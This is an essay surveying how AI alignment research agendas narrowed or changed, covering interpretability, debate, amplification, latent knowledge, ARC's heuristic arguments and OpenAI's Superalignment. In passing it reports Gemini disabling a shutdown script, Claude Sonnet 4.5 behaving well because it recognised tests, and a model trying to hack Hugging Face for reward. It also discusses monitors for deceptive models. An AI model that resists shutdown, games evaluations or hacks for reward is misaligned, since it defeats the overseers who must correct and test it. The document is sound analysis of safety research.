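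Smith and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that in hindsight they were less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They listed several explanations they could not tell apart, including that the concept might be too fuzzy for a few latents to express, or that the autoencoder might have missed the right latents. They called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify changing direction.

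One of the people behind the test gave Marks much the same answer, that the change of mind rested on accumulated evidence. Autoencoders had also disappointed on other tasks, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Technical faults kept surfacing, and the few successes seemed contrived or came from exploratory work. If autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, good uses should have been easier to find.

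Marks accepted much of this, but thought some of the evidence also applied to interpretability in general. When a simple method that doesn't use interpretability beats an autoencoder, he argued, the task usually needed interpretability less than people supposed. His objection therefore defends autoencoders by making interpretability in general look a little less necessary. He also conceded that many people had wanted autoencoders for a plan that required an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model, and that those people should probably change their minds. He had never been one of them, because he expects that if interpretability is ever useful, it will be useful while still vague.

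A test published in 2026 avoids the problem with probes. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on this data, setting the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity for each. In the more realistic version, where some directions are common and most are rare, all four kinds scored about 71% on the usual measure of reconstruction. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones.

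The fourth kind, called TopK, recovered 43%, and in a simpler version of the experiment with equally common concepts it recovered 99.9%. The 9% figure therefore doesn't apply to autoencoders in general. The experiment does show that an autoencoder can get a respectable reconstruction score while missing most of the features it should find, a possibility that had worried DeepMind's researchers about their work in 2024.

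Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary autoencoders trained on a real language model with versions in which they fixed some components at random values or kept them close to random values. The scores were surprisingly similar.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well written descriptions predict when a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
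| Detecting a concept with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "partly random" version that came closest to a trained autoencoder started from random directions, but training could then turn each of them by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room to learn. When the researchers froze the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and fact editing to about 0.6. The table still casts doubt on treating high scores on these measures as proof that an autoencoder has found a model's real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders and decline to judge autoencoders themselves.

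### DeepMind's smaller aim

In March 2025 the DeepMind team said it was giving autoencoder research a lower priority, "at least for the short term", and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. In the December post the team went further, writing that over the past year it had moved from "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering" to whatever work would best help artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well.

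Some of the team's reasons for narrowing its aim came from progress in AI. Models had begun to do things that safety researchers worry about, such as deceiving people or noticing that they were being tested, so a team could study these behaviors directly instead of waiting for a general theory. The team also took seriously the possibility that AGI would arrive within two to five years, and wanted work that could be useful by then.

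The team's other reasons came from interpretability itself. It was disappointed by progress on the ambitious aim, including its own. Autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts often compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain. The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", although it could not rule out success with more time and investment.

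The team proposed replacing the old aim with a specific goal for each project that would matter for safety, and then finding a "proxy task" that could be measured on today's models and would track progress towards that goal. It also recommended trying the simplest method first. The team had done this when Gemini, Google's own model, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they did not need to examine its internal workings.

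The post's main example came from Anthropic. The company's existing alignment tests found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. A team led by Jack Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and on one that suggested a real conversation. They then subtracted the difference from the model's activations as it ran, a technique called steering, and the measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%. They did this without understanding much of what was happening inside the model, and autoencoders did no better than simple subtraction.

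The example strongly supports the case for partial understanding, though 8% should not be taken as the model's true rate. The DeepMind team noted that the subtracted signal might contain something that provokes bad behaviour, though it doubted this explained the result, and that today's alignment tests are contrived. The example is also odd support for proxy tasks because, by the post's account, Lindsey's team started out curious about what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds measurable tasks helpful for checking a result at the end, but is wary of letting them direct the research.

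The team widened its definition of its subject while reducing its aim. It had previously worked on methods that both look inside a model and aim at understanding. It now included anything that does either, and described the change as a move from "mechanistic AND interpretability" to "mechanistic OR interpretability". The new definition covers steering Claude, which uses the model's internals but explains little, and reading Gemini's reasoning, which explains something without using the internals. The wider definition sensibly describes what the team's members are good at, but it also means that readers can no longer take a success in "interpretability" at DeepMind as a step towards reverse-engineering a network.

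In a list of common objections, the team included "Aren't you just giving up?" and answered "Maybe?" It then said that in a strictly technical sense it was, since it was suggesting that people give up on complete reverse-engineering, and that it felt great about its "actual goal" of making AGI go well. This counts as a concession, because the people who had pursued complete reverse-engineering said publicly that they no longer did. But the phrase "actual goal" makes the loss look smaller than it was. The team was more exact in a footnote, where it explained that reverse-engineering used to be its guiding aim and that helping with AGI was the hoped-for result.

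### The defence of full understanding

Within days, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the aim that DeepMind had dropped, which it defines as fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was speaking for himself. He thought claims that the aim was dead were exaggerated.

Gao compared partial methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs, where each message gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A programmer who opens a proper debugger often discovers at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks full understanding would help in the same way when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be scheming or might only appear to be.

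His other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. He compares such fixes to changing settings at random until broken software runs again. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough. A commenter who agreed added that once developers act on the signals from a partial method, they encourage models to hide whatever it detects. Someone who understood the cause of a problem could correct the cause itself.

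DeepMind's researchers had complained that ambitious work gave them no reliable way to measure progress. Gao disagreed. Researchers can test a written explanation of a component by replacing the component's real activity with the activity the explanation predicts and measuring how much worse the model performs. They can test an explanation of a behaviour by switching off every part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to work up to the stricter ones. Gao thought the real problem was social, because nobody wants to publish a result that is more rigorous than the last one but looks no more impressive.

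Gao also reported progress. In 2022 researchers had explained how a small model works out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words and have 64 channels each, and it left out another major part of the network. Gao's team could now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter test. He acknowledged that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be simple inside, whereas the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. He hoped the field could produce a fully interpretable GPT-1, the 2018 model that began OpenAI's GPT series, and learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

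This is a serious case, and its argument about future systems is the strongest part, because a safety method that works only on current models would fail when people most needed it. The evidence of progress is weaker because it comes from models that researchers built to be easy to explain. Gao himself acknowledged that full understanding "might not even be possible".

One reader asked what the word "ambitious" still meant in that case. The reader argued that no person could understand the whole system, because a capable model contains far more detail than a person can hold. Even with enough time, a person could not answer any particular question about the system with certainty, since that would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The remaining hope was for answers more reliable than those of pragmatic methods, though short of proof. If Gao had "retreated this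 far back", the reader wrote, it was unclear why he did not call the work pragmatic as well.

The question matters because the ambitious side could be narrowing its aim too. Gao had conceded that the field has no watertight definition of "full understanding". Without one, people could gradually apply the term to smaller and smaller achievements, and no single document would mark the change. The reader wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue because they seemed likelier to apply to very different future systems.

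The argument continued into 2026. *AlgZoo*, posted that January, presents a set of "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters" (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-1 has more than 100 million. These small models may still prove interpretable, but the gap in size suggests how far the ambitious programme has to go. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is still pursuing it. In *Returning to ARC*, its new executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations of how networks behave "an ambitious bet" and makes it the main focus of the next six months.

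Pragmatic work has also been criticized. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and are then judged against methods that skip it. The research that survives is whatever does well in that comparison, which may not be the research that taught anyone anything. DeepMind had already argued that a proxy task can itself measure understanding. In one such task, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. This answer holds as long as teams choose tasks of that kind, but the approach doesn't require them to. Korznikov's results also count against the pragmatic side, because partly random autoencoders did well on measures that included two practical tasks, detecting concepts and editing facts. Badly chosen tasks can therefore mislead pragmatic researchers much as reconstruction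 scores once misled the field.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, a rare example in this field of a goal with a date. In the same essay, he bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he compared to an MRI scan.

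Neither statement is a promise of complete reverse-engineering, although Amodei described his field's original goal as a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. A company could detect most problems in a model while much of it stayed unexplained, just as a doctor can find most tumours without understanding the whole body. The 2027 goal is therefore already narrower, though Amodei presented it alongside the larger hope, which he did not withdraw.

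As of October 2026, Anthropic's goal is not yet due, and "by 2027" could mean the first day of that year or the last. The larger difficulty is that "most model problems" implies a total, and Amodei did not say how anyone would count the problems that interpretability fails to detect. Researchers could plant known faults in a model and see how many the tools find. Anthropic had tried this before the essay, with one planted fault and several teams of investigators. Several of the teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Marks, who worked on the exercise, later noted that searching the training data by meaning had also done well, which makes the exercise weaker evidence for the tools. The repair of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests is better evidence that looking inside a model can help, but it is one case.

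If Anthropic announces in 2027 that interpretability now detects many problems, or helps to detect them, readers should compare that claim with the goal of "reliably" detecting "most" problems. People could also easily treat the five-to-ten-year bet as the original goal.

### How open the narrowing was

DeepMind's team did most of what an outsider could ask for. It named the old aim and the new one in a single document and said it had once pursued the old one. It published negative results at length, including one that was the opposite of what it had predicted, and admitted to "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 work. It didn't claim that the old aim was impossible, and said some people should keep pursuing it. It also raised and denied the suspicion that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google, pointing out that researchers outside the AI companies had argued for much the same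 approach, and nothing on the record contradicts the denial.

The team described its former aim from memory, without quoting an earlier statement of it, so readers can't tell how firmly it had committed itself. When it discussed whether too many people work on reverse-engineering, it called this something "we once tried to do, and often discussed", but found it hard to say how much of it people did in practice. If the team had mostly been building autoencoders and hoping they would lead to full understanding, then its work changed less than its stated aim.

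The date of the pivot is vague too. The team announced it in December 2025 but said it had happened over the past year. In a March 2025 post, the team had already questioned whether a model contains a set of "true concepts" and argued that imperfect understanding would be enough for several important purposes. Someone who read only that post would have learned that the team was putting one tool aside, but might not have guessed that it was also dropping the larger aim. The tool did not disappear either. Three weeks after the December post, DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, named after the collection of autoencoders used in the probing tests.

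It is also hard to say what kind of failure, if any, the team was reporting. Its disappointment with slow progress suggests that work toward the aim had stalled, while its wish for results within a few years suggests that the work was merely too slow. The team gave both reasons, then wrote that its strongest argument was that the new approach seemed to work well. That may be true, but it gives anyone later considering reverse-engineering little basis for judging whether the aim is out of reach.

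The team said least about the original reason for explaining everything in a network, which was that people could then be sure it was not deceiving them. The new projects might catch a particular deception, or explain one after somebody has noticed it, and Nanda said plainly that they would not solve safety by themselves. Their supporters may be right that full assurance was never possible. But in the December post, the team argued that near-complete reverse-engineering is unnecessary for AGI to go well, without saying directly that dropping this aim also meant giving up the promise of certainty. Readers who had valued the old aim for that promise had to infer this. The researcher Richard Ngo, replying to the post, saw the change as part of a wider pattern of giving up.

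## Successor programmes: from amplification and debate to heuristic arguments

DeepMind's interpretability team settled for a smaller aim but stayed together and kept its name. Researchers can also start a successor programme and say little about the old plan. Nearly every plan in alignment inherits people, a problem or funding from an earlier one, so calling a plan a successor is not enough to establish whether it is the same agenda in a later form.

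Researchers count agendas in different ways. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the field had gained many research groups but basically no new agendas, because almost all the existing ones were at least five years old. The commenter gave the example of eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano and two colleagues set out in 2021. This was a different approach to supervision from Christiano's five years earlier, but the commenter classed the two as one agenda because both concern "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Someone who counts by method would find at least four agendas in the same work.

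A more useful test is whether success in the new programme would advance the old aim. Compass, the invented successor to Lantern, did not advance the lie translator. If its founders had instead studied how models store beliefs because the translator needed that knowledge, success would have brought the translator closer, and Lantern would have continued under a new name. Christiano's line of work includes successors of both kinds.

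### Iterated amplification and HCH

People can tell whether a model has summarised a page well, but not easily whether its plan for a national power grid is safe, so they can't train it by grading such plans. In the second half of the 2010s Christiano, who was at OpenAI for much of that time, proposed iterated amplification as a way round this problem.

Amplification starts with a person and a weak model that imitates that person. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of the model and assembles an answer from the replies. This answer should be somewhat better than one the person would give alone. The developers then train a new model to imitate the whole group's answers directly, and the person starts again with the new model as the helper. Christiano hoped that many rounds would produce a system as capable as one trained by ordinary methods, but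 with judgements that could still be traced back to a person's.

Christiano described the ideal end point in *Humans Consulting HCH*, first published in 2016. The acronym is recursive because the process is. A person answers a question with help from a machine that perfectly imitates what she would say if she had such a machine. If each person may ask ten questions and the chain stops after three levels, 1,110 imitated people contribute to one answer, and none of them has to think for long. Christiano called this the best precisely specified model he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", but added that it was "pretty problematic".

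In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried the training loop on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program split up the questions in place of a person. The model never saw the correct answers, but it learned nearly as well as a model that did. The loop therefore works when somebody already knows how to divide the problem. The experiment did not test whether people can divide a question like "Is this plan safe?", which the case for HCH depends on.

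### Ought's experiments and Elicit

Factored cognition is the claim that people can do difficult thinking by dividing it into small, mostly independent tasks. Sceptics point out that splitting up a problem often goes badly in ordinary organisations because nobody understands the whole of it. Defenders answer that HCH would differ from a company in important ways. For instance, its members would all be copies of one well-meaning person.

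Ought, a nonprofit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, tested the claim on people. In an experiment reported in January 2020, its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. They showed each participant a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some of the false claims by noticing an implausible step. But they disagreed so much about which steps were valid that Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps. It thought larger trees of argument, more kinds of evidence and better instructions would help.

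Later that year Ought was building a forecasting tool called Elicit, which by 2021 had become a research assistant that uses language models to find papers and extract their findings. In 2022 Ought's leaders explained the reasoning, arguing that developers should supervise the steps a system takes to reach an answer instead of rewarding results that look good, and that a research assistant was a good place to practise this. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

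Elicit kept part of the method, splitting literature reviews into steps and using language models in place of human participants. The aim changed more, because Elicit can succeed by finding researchers the right papers without anyone learning whether people who each see a fragment can match careful judgement on a question that none of them could check alone. Ought published both its discouraging result and its reasons for building Elicit. Its 2022 explanation was mostly about the future, so it is unclear whether Ought thought the human experiments had failed or had simply found a better way to run them. The second is quite plausible, because OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months after the January 2020 report, and a language model costs much less than a human participant.

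### Debate and the arguments nobody can check

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a related method. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. Irving and his co-authors hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, the honest debater would win, and a person could judge answers too difficult to work out unaided.

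Their theoretical argument was that a judge doesn't need to examine everything. Checking alone that a chess move is best means considering every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. If two expert players disagree about the move, the judge can follow just the line of play they dispute. In the idealised version, where both debaters play perfectly, debate lets a judge who could otherwise check only short proofs settle a much larger class of problems.

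"AI safety via debate" also includes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, and two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. The result is encouraging, but a pixel can't mislead in the way a long argument about economics can.

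Christiano and Beth Barnes, also at OpenAI, then tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop most of them. In December 2020 they reported one they could not fix, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents an argument with many steps, one of which is wrong, and the honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step. Saying that there is a mistake somewhere doesn't help, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

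Barnes and Christiano wrote that the problem might be an important limit on amplification as well as debate. This makes sense, because a person who relies on helpers for a hundred sub-answers can't find a hidden flaw among them either. Their post is the closest thing to a joint statement of difficulty for the two methods, and it was written by people who had worked on them.

Work on debate continued with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2025, when Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In this version, one debater, the "prover", breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the "estimator", gives each of them a probability. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim. The estimator no longer has to find the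 flaw. If neither side knows which of a hundred steps is wrong, the estimator can slightly lower its probability for every step, which leaves the prover no particular estimate to attack.

They proved that an honest debater can win under these rules without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't flip when the probabilities of the smaller claims change a little. An honest prover therefore has to find an argument that tolerates small doubts about its steps, and the proof doesn't guarantee that every true answer has one. They named the problem that stopped the older protocols and gave the condition under which the new one avoids it. The new protocol differs from the 2018 proposal in method but keeps its aim and the rest of its agenda.

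### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). That December he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), illustrates the problem with the example of a model that predicts camera footage in order to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict that the footage will look normal, while something in its internal calculations reflects that the money is gone. The developers want to extract that information about the money.

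They could train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions about the bank. Two different reporters would do equally well in training: one that translates what the model knows into plain answers, and one that predicts what a person watching the footage would say. Both give the same answers whenever the trainers can check the truth, so the training examples give no reason to prefer the translator. The reporters disagree when the camera has been tampered with, which is when the trainers most need the right answer.

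Christiano, Cotra and Xu explained in the report why amplification would not be enough. They considered using AI helpers to improve people's understanding until it matched the model's, and then described a case in which this fails. Training might find a representation of the world that people couldn't reach through science in any reasonable time, even with help. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so one believable failure was enough for them to look elsewhere. They did not claim that amplification would fail in practice, and a reader could reasonably still use it for ordinary problems.

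ARC then asked the public for solutions. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in early 2022, much of it for ideas ARC already had counterexamples to. The problem stayed open. The visitor found ELK convincing as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. This is one person's impression, but it fits ARC's habit in those years of testing a proposal by imagining a case that would defeat it.

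### Heuristic arguments

In November 2022 Christiano, Xu and Eric Neyman published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. They use "heuristic argument" to mean one that estimates a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n, so if the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, there would be about 6,250 pairs below one million. But if n is odd then n + 2 is odd too, which makes a pair likelier, and divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes also matters. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about 8,250. The true count is 8,169, so the estimate is close even though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

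Christiano explained the connection with the bank in a separate post the same month. Suppose ARC had an explanation of this kind for why a model's predictions come true in training, roughly that the camera shows money because the money is there. A monitor could then raise an alarm when the model makes the same prediction for a reason the explanation doesn't cover. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It would not need a reporter that puts the model's knowledge into words, so ARC changed its method but kept the burglar and the camera as the problem to solve.

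ARC's blog later described its focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as intended. ARC also tried the ideas on language models. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton presented work on estimating how often a model gives an output too rare to observe by running the model many times. Methods that searched for inputs likely to trigger the output did better than methods that reasoned from the statistics of the model's internals, although the second kind was closer to what ARC hoped would work. Both beat plain sampling. The team then moved to theory about much simpler networks.

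That theory centres on the matching sampling principle, which dates from about 2025. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post giving one researcher's own views, illustrates it with the numbers below 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Someone who checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1 would estimate 40/1,000, or 0.04. A "mechanistic" estimator starts from the argument that about half the numbers should have each score and that one number's score is no evidence about another's. Its initial estimate is therefore zero, which it adjusts only for the numbers checked, giving 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is also extremely close to zero.

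The estimator does not rely on unseen cases resembling observed ones. ARC wants this property because a deceptive model could behave well on every test and badly afterwards. The principle is a conjecture that, for networks of a given design with random internal settings, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on average for one simple type of network, and has launched a public contest to improve on its methods.

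Trained networks are harder, because training gives them structure that random ones lack. ARC's researcher admits that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and writes that continued failure to find good small examples "will be a huge red flag". David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, wrote a series on the plan's difficulties, and in one instalment, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he also gives his reason for optimism. He considers the objection that a procedure for finding explanations would not know which facts to store separately and which to derive from a deeper theory. He replies that one could have said the same of neural networks, which have too little room to memorise that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, yet training somehow finds the right compromise. This weakens the objection but doesn't show how to build the procedure.

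The researcher now marks anomaly detection, the link back to the bank, as "optional" in his list of ingredients. He writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined conjecture, that he can't begin to explain how it would work, and that it is mostly "on the back burner". Some of his colleagues remain optimistic.

Christiano, who had left for the US government's AI safety institute in 2024, came back to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he separates the plan into two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He also calls the plan a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and,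 unlike the leaders of most agendas in the field, estimates how soon a failure could become clear. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant probability of learning so within 6 to 12 months.

### Which moves were explained

Researchers publicly explained most of the moves from one programme to the next, often on technical grounds. They were less clear about what happened to the programme they were leaving.

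| Move | Published reason | Left for the reader to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Ought's human experiments to Elicit, 2020–22 | The case for supervising steps instead of results | Whether Ought thought the experiments had failed |
| Amplification and debate to latent knowledge, 2020–21 | Obfuscated arguments, and a case in which helpers can't raise people to the model's level | Whether Christiano still expected to use amplification |
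| Latent knowledge to heuristic arguments, 2022 | Christiano's post on detecting anomalies | Very little |
| Heuristic arguments to the matching sampling principle, 2024–26 | The researcher's account of how the agenda changed | Whether anomaly detection will be taken up again |
| Debate to prover-estimator debate, 2025 | The obfuscation problem, named in the title | Very little |

ARC's successive plans up to 2022 form one agenda, if the test is whether success in the new work would serve the old aim. An explanation good enough to expose the tampered camera would solve the central case of latent knowledge, which would remove an obstacle to supervising systems that know more than people do. The connection is weaker after 2022, because a perfect estimator for random networks would help only if ARC could extend it to trained networks and real data, and then find a way to use the explanations.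 Christiano has not dropped the older problem. He says in *Returning to ARC* that the group has spent little time on it recently because it expects finding explanations at all to be the main bottleneck, and he refers readers to an old post. In reply to a reader, he said he had some thoughts about how to refer to a hidden fact, such as the presence of a diamond, but that they were far from a complete story.

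Postponing the hardest part is sensible when everything depends on an earlier step, but it also means that ARC could make real progress for years without learning whether latent knowledge can be elicited. A funder who joined in 2021 because of the bank robbery example would have to read the posts closely to see how far ARC's current work is from that example.

### The ideas a forum thread called abandoned

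A thread on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared, asked which alignment ideas the field had approximately abandoned. The person who asked began with six:

- impact measures, which penalise an AI for changing the world more than its task requires
- quantilisers, which choose at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best one
- market making, in which one model predicts what a person will finally believe and another offers arguments that might change the prediction
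- STEM AI, which learns only science and engineering, so that it knows little about people
- microscope AI, a powerful model that nobody allows to act, and that researchers study from the inside to learn what it has learned
- CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's goals while it is still learning what they are

Somebody asked whether "abandoned" meant correctly abandoned or only abandoned in practice, and the answer was the second. The list therefore shows which ideas people lost interest in, not whether the ideas were wrong. Another reply added HCH, so this reader thought Christiano's early proposal had been abandoned, while the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum would have found the same agenda continuing in ELK.

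The most interesting reply argued that developers now use quantilisation by accident. When they train a language model with rewards, they commonly add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In symbols, training tries to maximise

E[R(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where R is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the model's own outputs. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they separate. A quantiliser also starts from a trusted source of actions and improves on it only to a limited degree. According to the reply, developers adopted the penalty because outputs "turned to mush" without it.

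The two methods are similar, but their guarantees differ. Jessica Taylor of MIRI, who proposed quantilisers in 2015, showed that a quantiliser picking from the top 1% of trusted actions can make no action more than 100 times likelier than it was under the trusted source. A disastrous action with a chance of one in a billion can therefore rise to at most one in ten million. The quantiliser's KL divergence from its trusted source is ln 100, or about 4.6. A model limited only to the same total divergence could take the disastrous action about a quarter of the time, because the divergence is an average and a large increase in the chance of one action can account for all of it. If a faulty reward favours the disaster strongly enough, training will push the model towards it.

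In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) proved that the penalty also becomes unreliable for an advanced system when the reference model is a predictor that has learned to imitate a trusted person. Roughly, a good predictor has to give some probability to behaviour it has never seen, and the system can exploit this. Today's systems are too weak to show the exact failure, but Cohen and colleagues trained a language model and found signs that the theory may matter in practice.

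The reference model can also change. The person who made the comparison worried that developers might train in stages and penalise only the distance from the previous stage, so that small departures add up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* confirms that the reference is sometimes an earlier checkpoint from the same kind of training, although it is most often the model from before that training. *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base* describes proximal policy optimisation, a popular method that limits each update relative to the model just before it. This does not limit the total change over many updates. The penalty still resembles quantilisation, but developers who adopted it to keep text readable have no reason to preserve the part that mattered for safety.

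According to the same reply, a second accidental survival is myopia, the idea of giving an AI a short horizon so that it won't want to influence the world in large ways. Developers often reward a chatbot for one reply and end the exercise there, so nothing it causes later affects its score. This is closer to the original proposal because it does shorten the horizon. But the reply left open whether developers still train this way, and for a coding agent the exercise may last as long as the task. A short horizon also doesn't keep the effects small. Christiano describes current systems as obsessed with the immediate task, and mentions in the same post a model that tried to hack into the company Hugging Face to get reward.

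Others disputed the list itself. One person replied that market making was no more abandoned than amplification or debate, because researchers find all of these techniques hard to get working. The 2025 protocol shows that some researchers are still trying to make debate work. Another person counted language models that write code and formal mathematical proofs as microscope AI. This seems wrong, since writing a proof is a way of acting, and microscope AI was meant to make it unnecessary for the model to act. A better example is a 2023 project in which Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from inside the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then played the relevant positions better.

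Research on CIRL has continued under another name, although one commenter described it as basically the right idea, hard to make robust when the designers' assumptions about people are wrong, and largely abandoned. Researchers around Stuart Russell, one of its inventors, now mostly write about "assistance games". In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues published a way to solve these games at a larger scale, with an assistant that helps people build in the game Minecraft without being told what they want to build. The machine still has to serve a goal that only the person knows, so a success would also have counted as a success for CIRL. Someone searching for "CIRL" could easily miss this work.

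## Closing a programme without saying whether it failed: OpenAI's Superalignment

Christiano and DeepMind's interpretability team chose to change direction and could explain why. The researchers on OpenAI's Superalignment team had less say. OpenAI launched the team in July 2023 with a goal, a deadline and the promise of a large budget. It closed the team ten months later, and did not say at the time whether it was still pursuing the goal.

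### The plan of July 2023

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) they stated their goal as "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". By superintelligence they meant AI much smarter than people, and they explained in a footnote that they chose it over artificial general intelligence because it was the harder target. They expected existing methods to fail at that level because reinforcement learning from human feedback works only while people can judge what a model is doing.

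The Superalignment team planned to have AI do most of the work. It would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on the rest of the problem. The difficulty was making the first automated researcher trustworthy. The team would have to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, partly by using other AI systems to help judge the results. The team also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model, and to train some misaligned models on purpose to check that its methods caught them.

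Few alignment researchers have published an aim as clear as Superalignment's, which had a rough standard of success and a four-year deadline that falls in July 2027. Sutskever and Leike wrote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that they had solved it. They admitted they were "not guaranteed to succeed" and hoped that, if they fell short, their findings would at least let others "plan appropriately".

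OpenAI was less clear about who would get the compute. The announcement opened by saying that OpenAI was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Most readers would take this to mean that the team would get the compute. Further down, OpenAI promised the 20% "over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, called the team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute, which could mean that they would share the compute. On either reading, the compute was for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its separate work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

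Superalignment was itself partly a successor programme. Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The earlier team had planned to train AI systems to do alignment research. Superalignment kept this central idea, and OpenAI added a deadline and a budget.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

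In December 2023 the team released its first paper, according to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). Researchers cannot yet observe people supervising a superintelligence, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogy in which a small language model supervises a large one.

They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the "student", on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed the best it could do. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the student closed:

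performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

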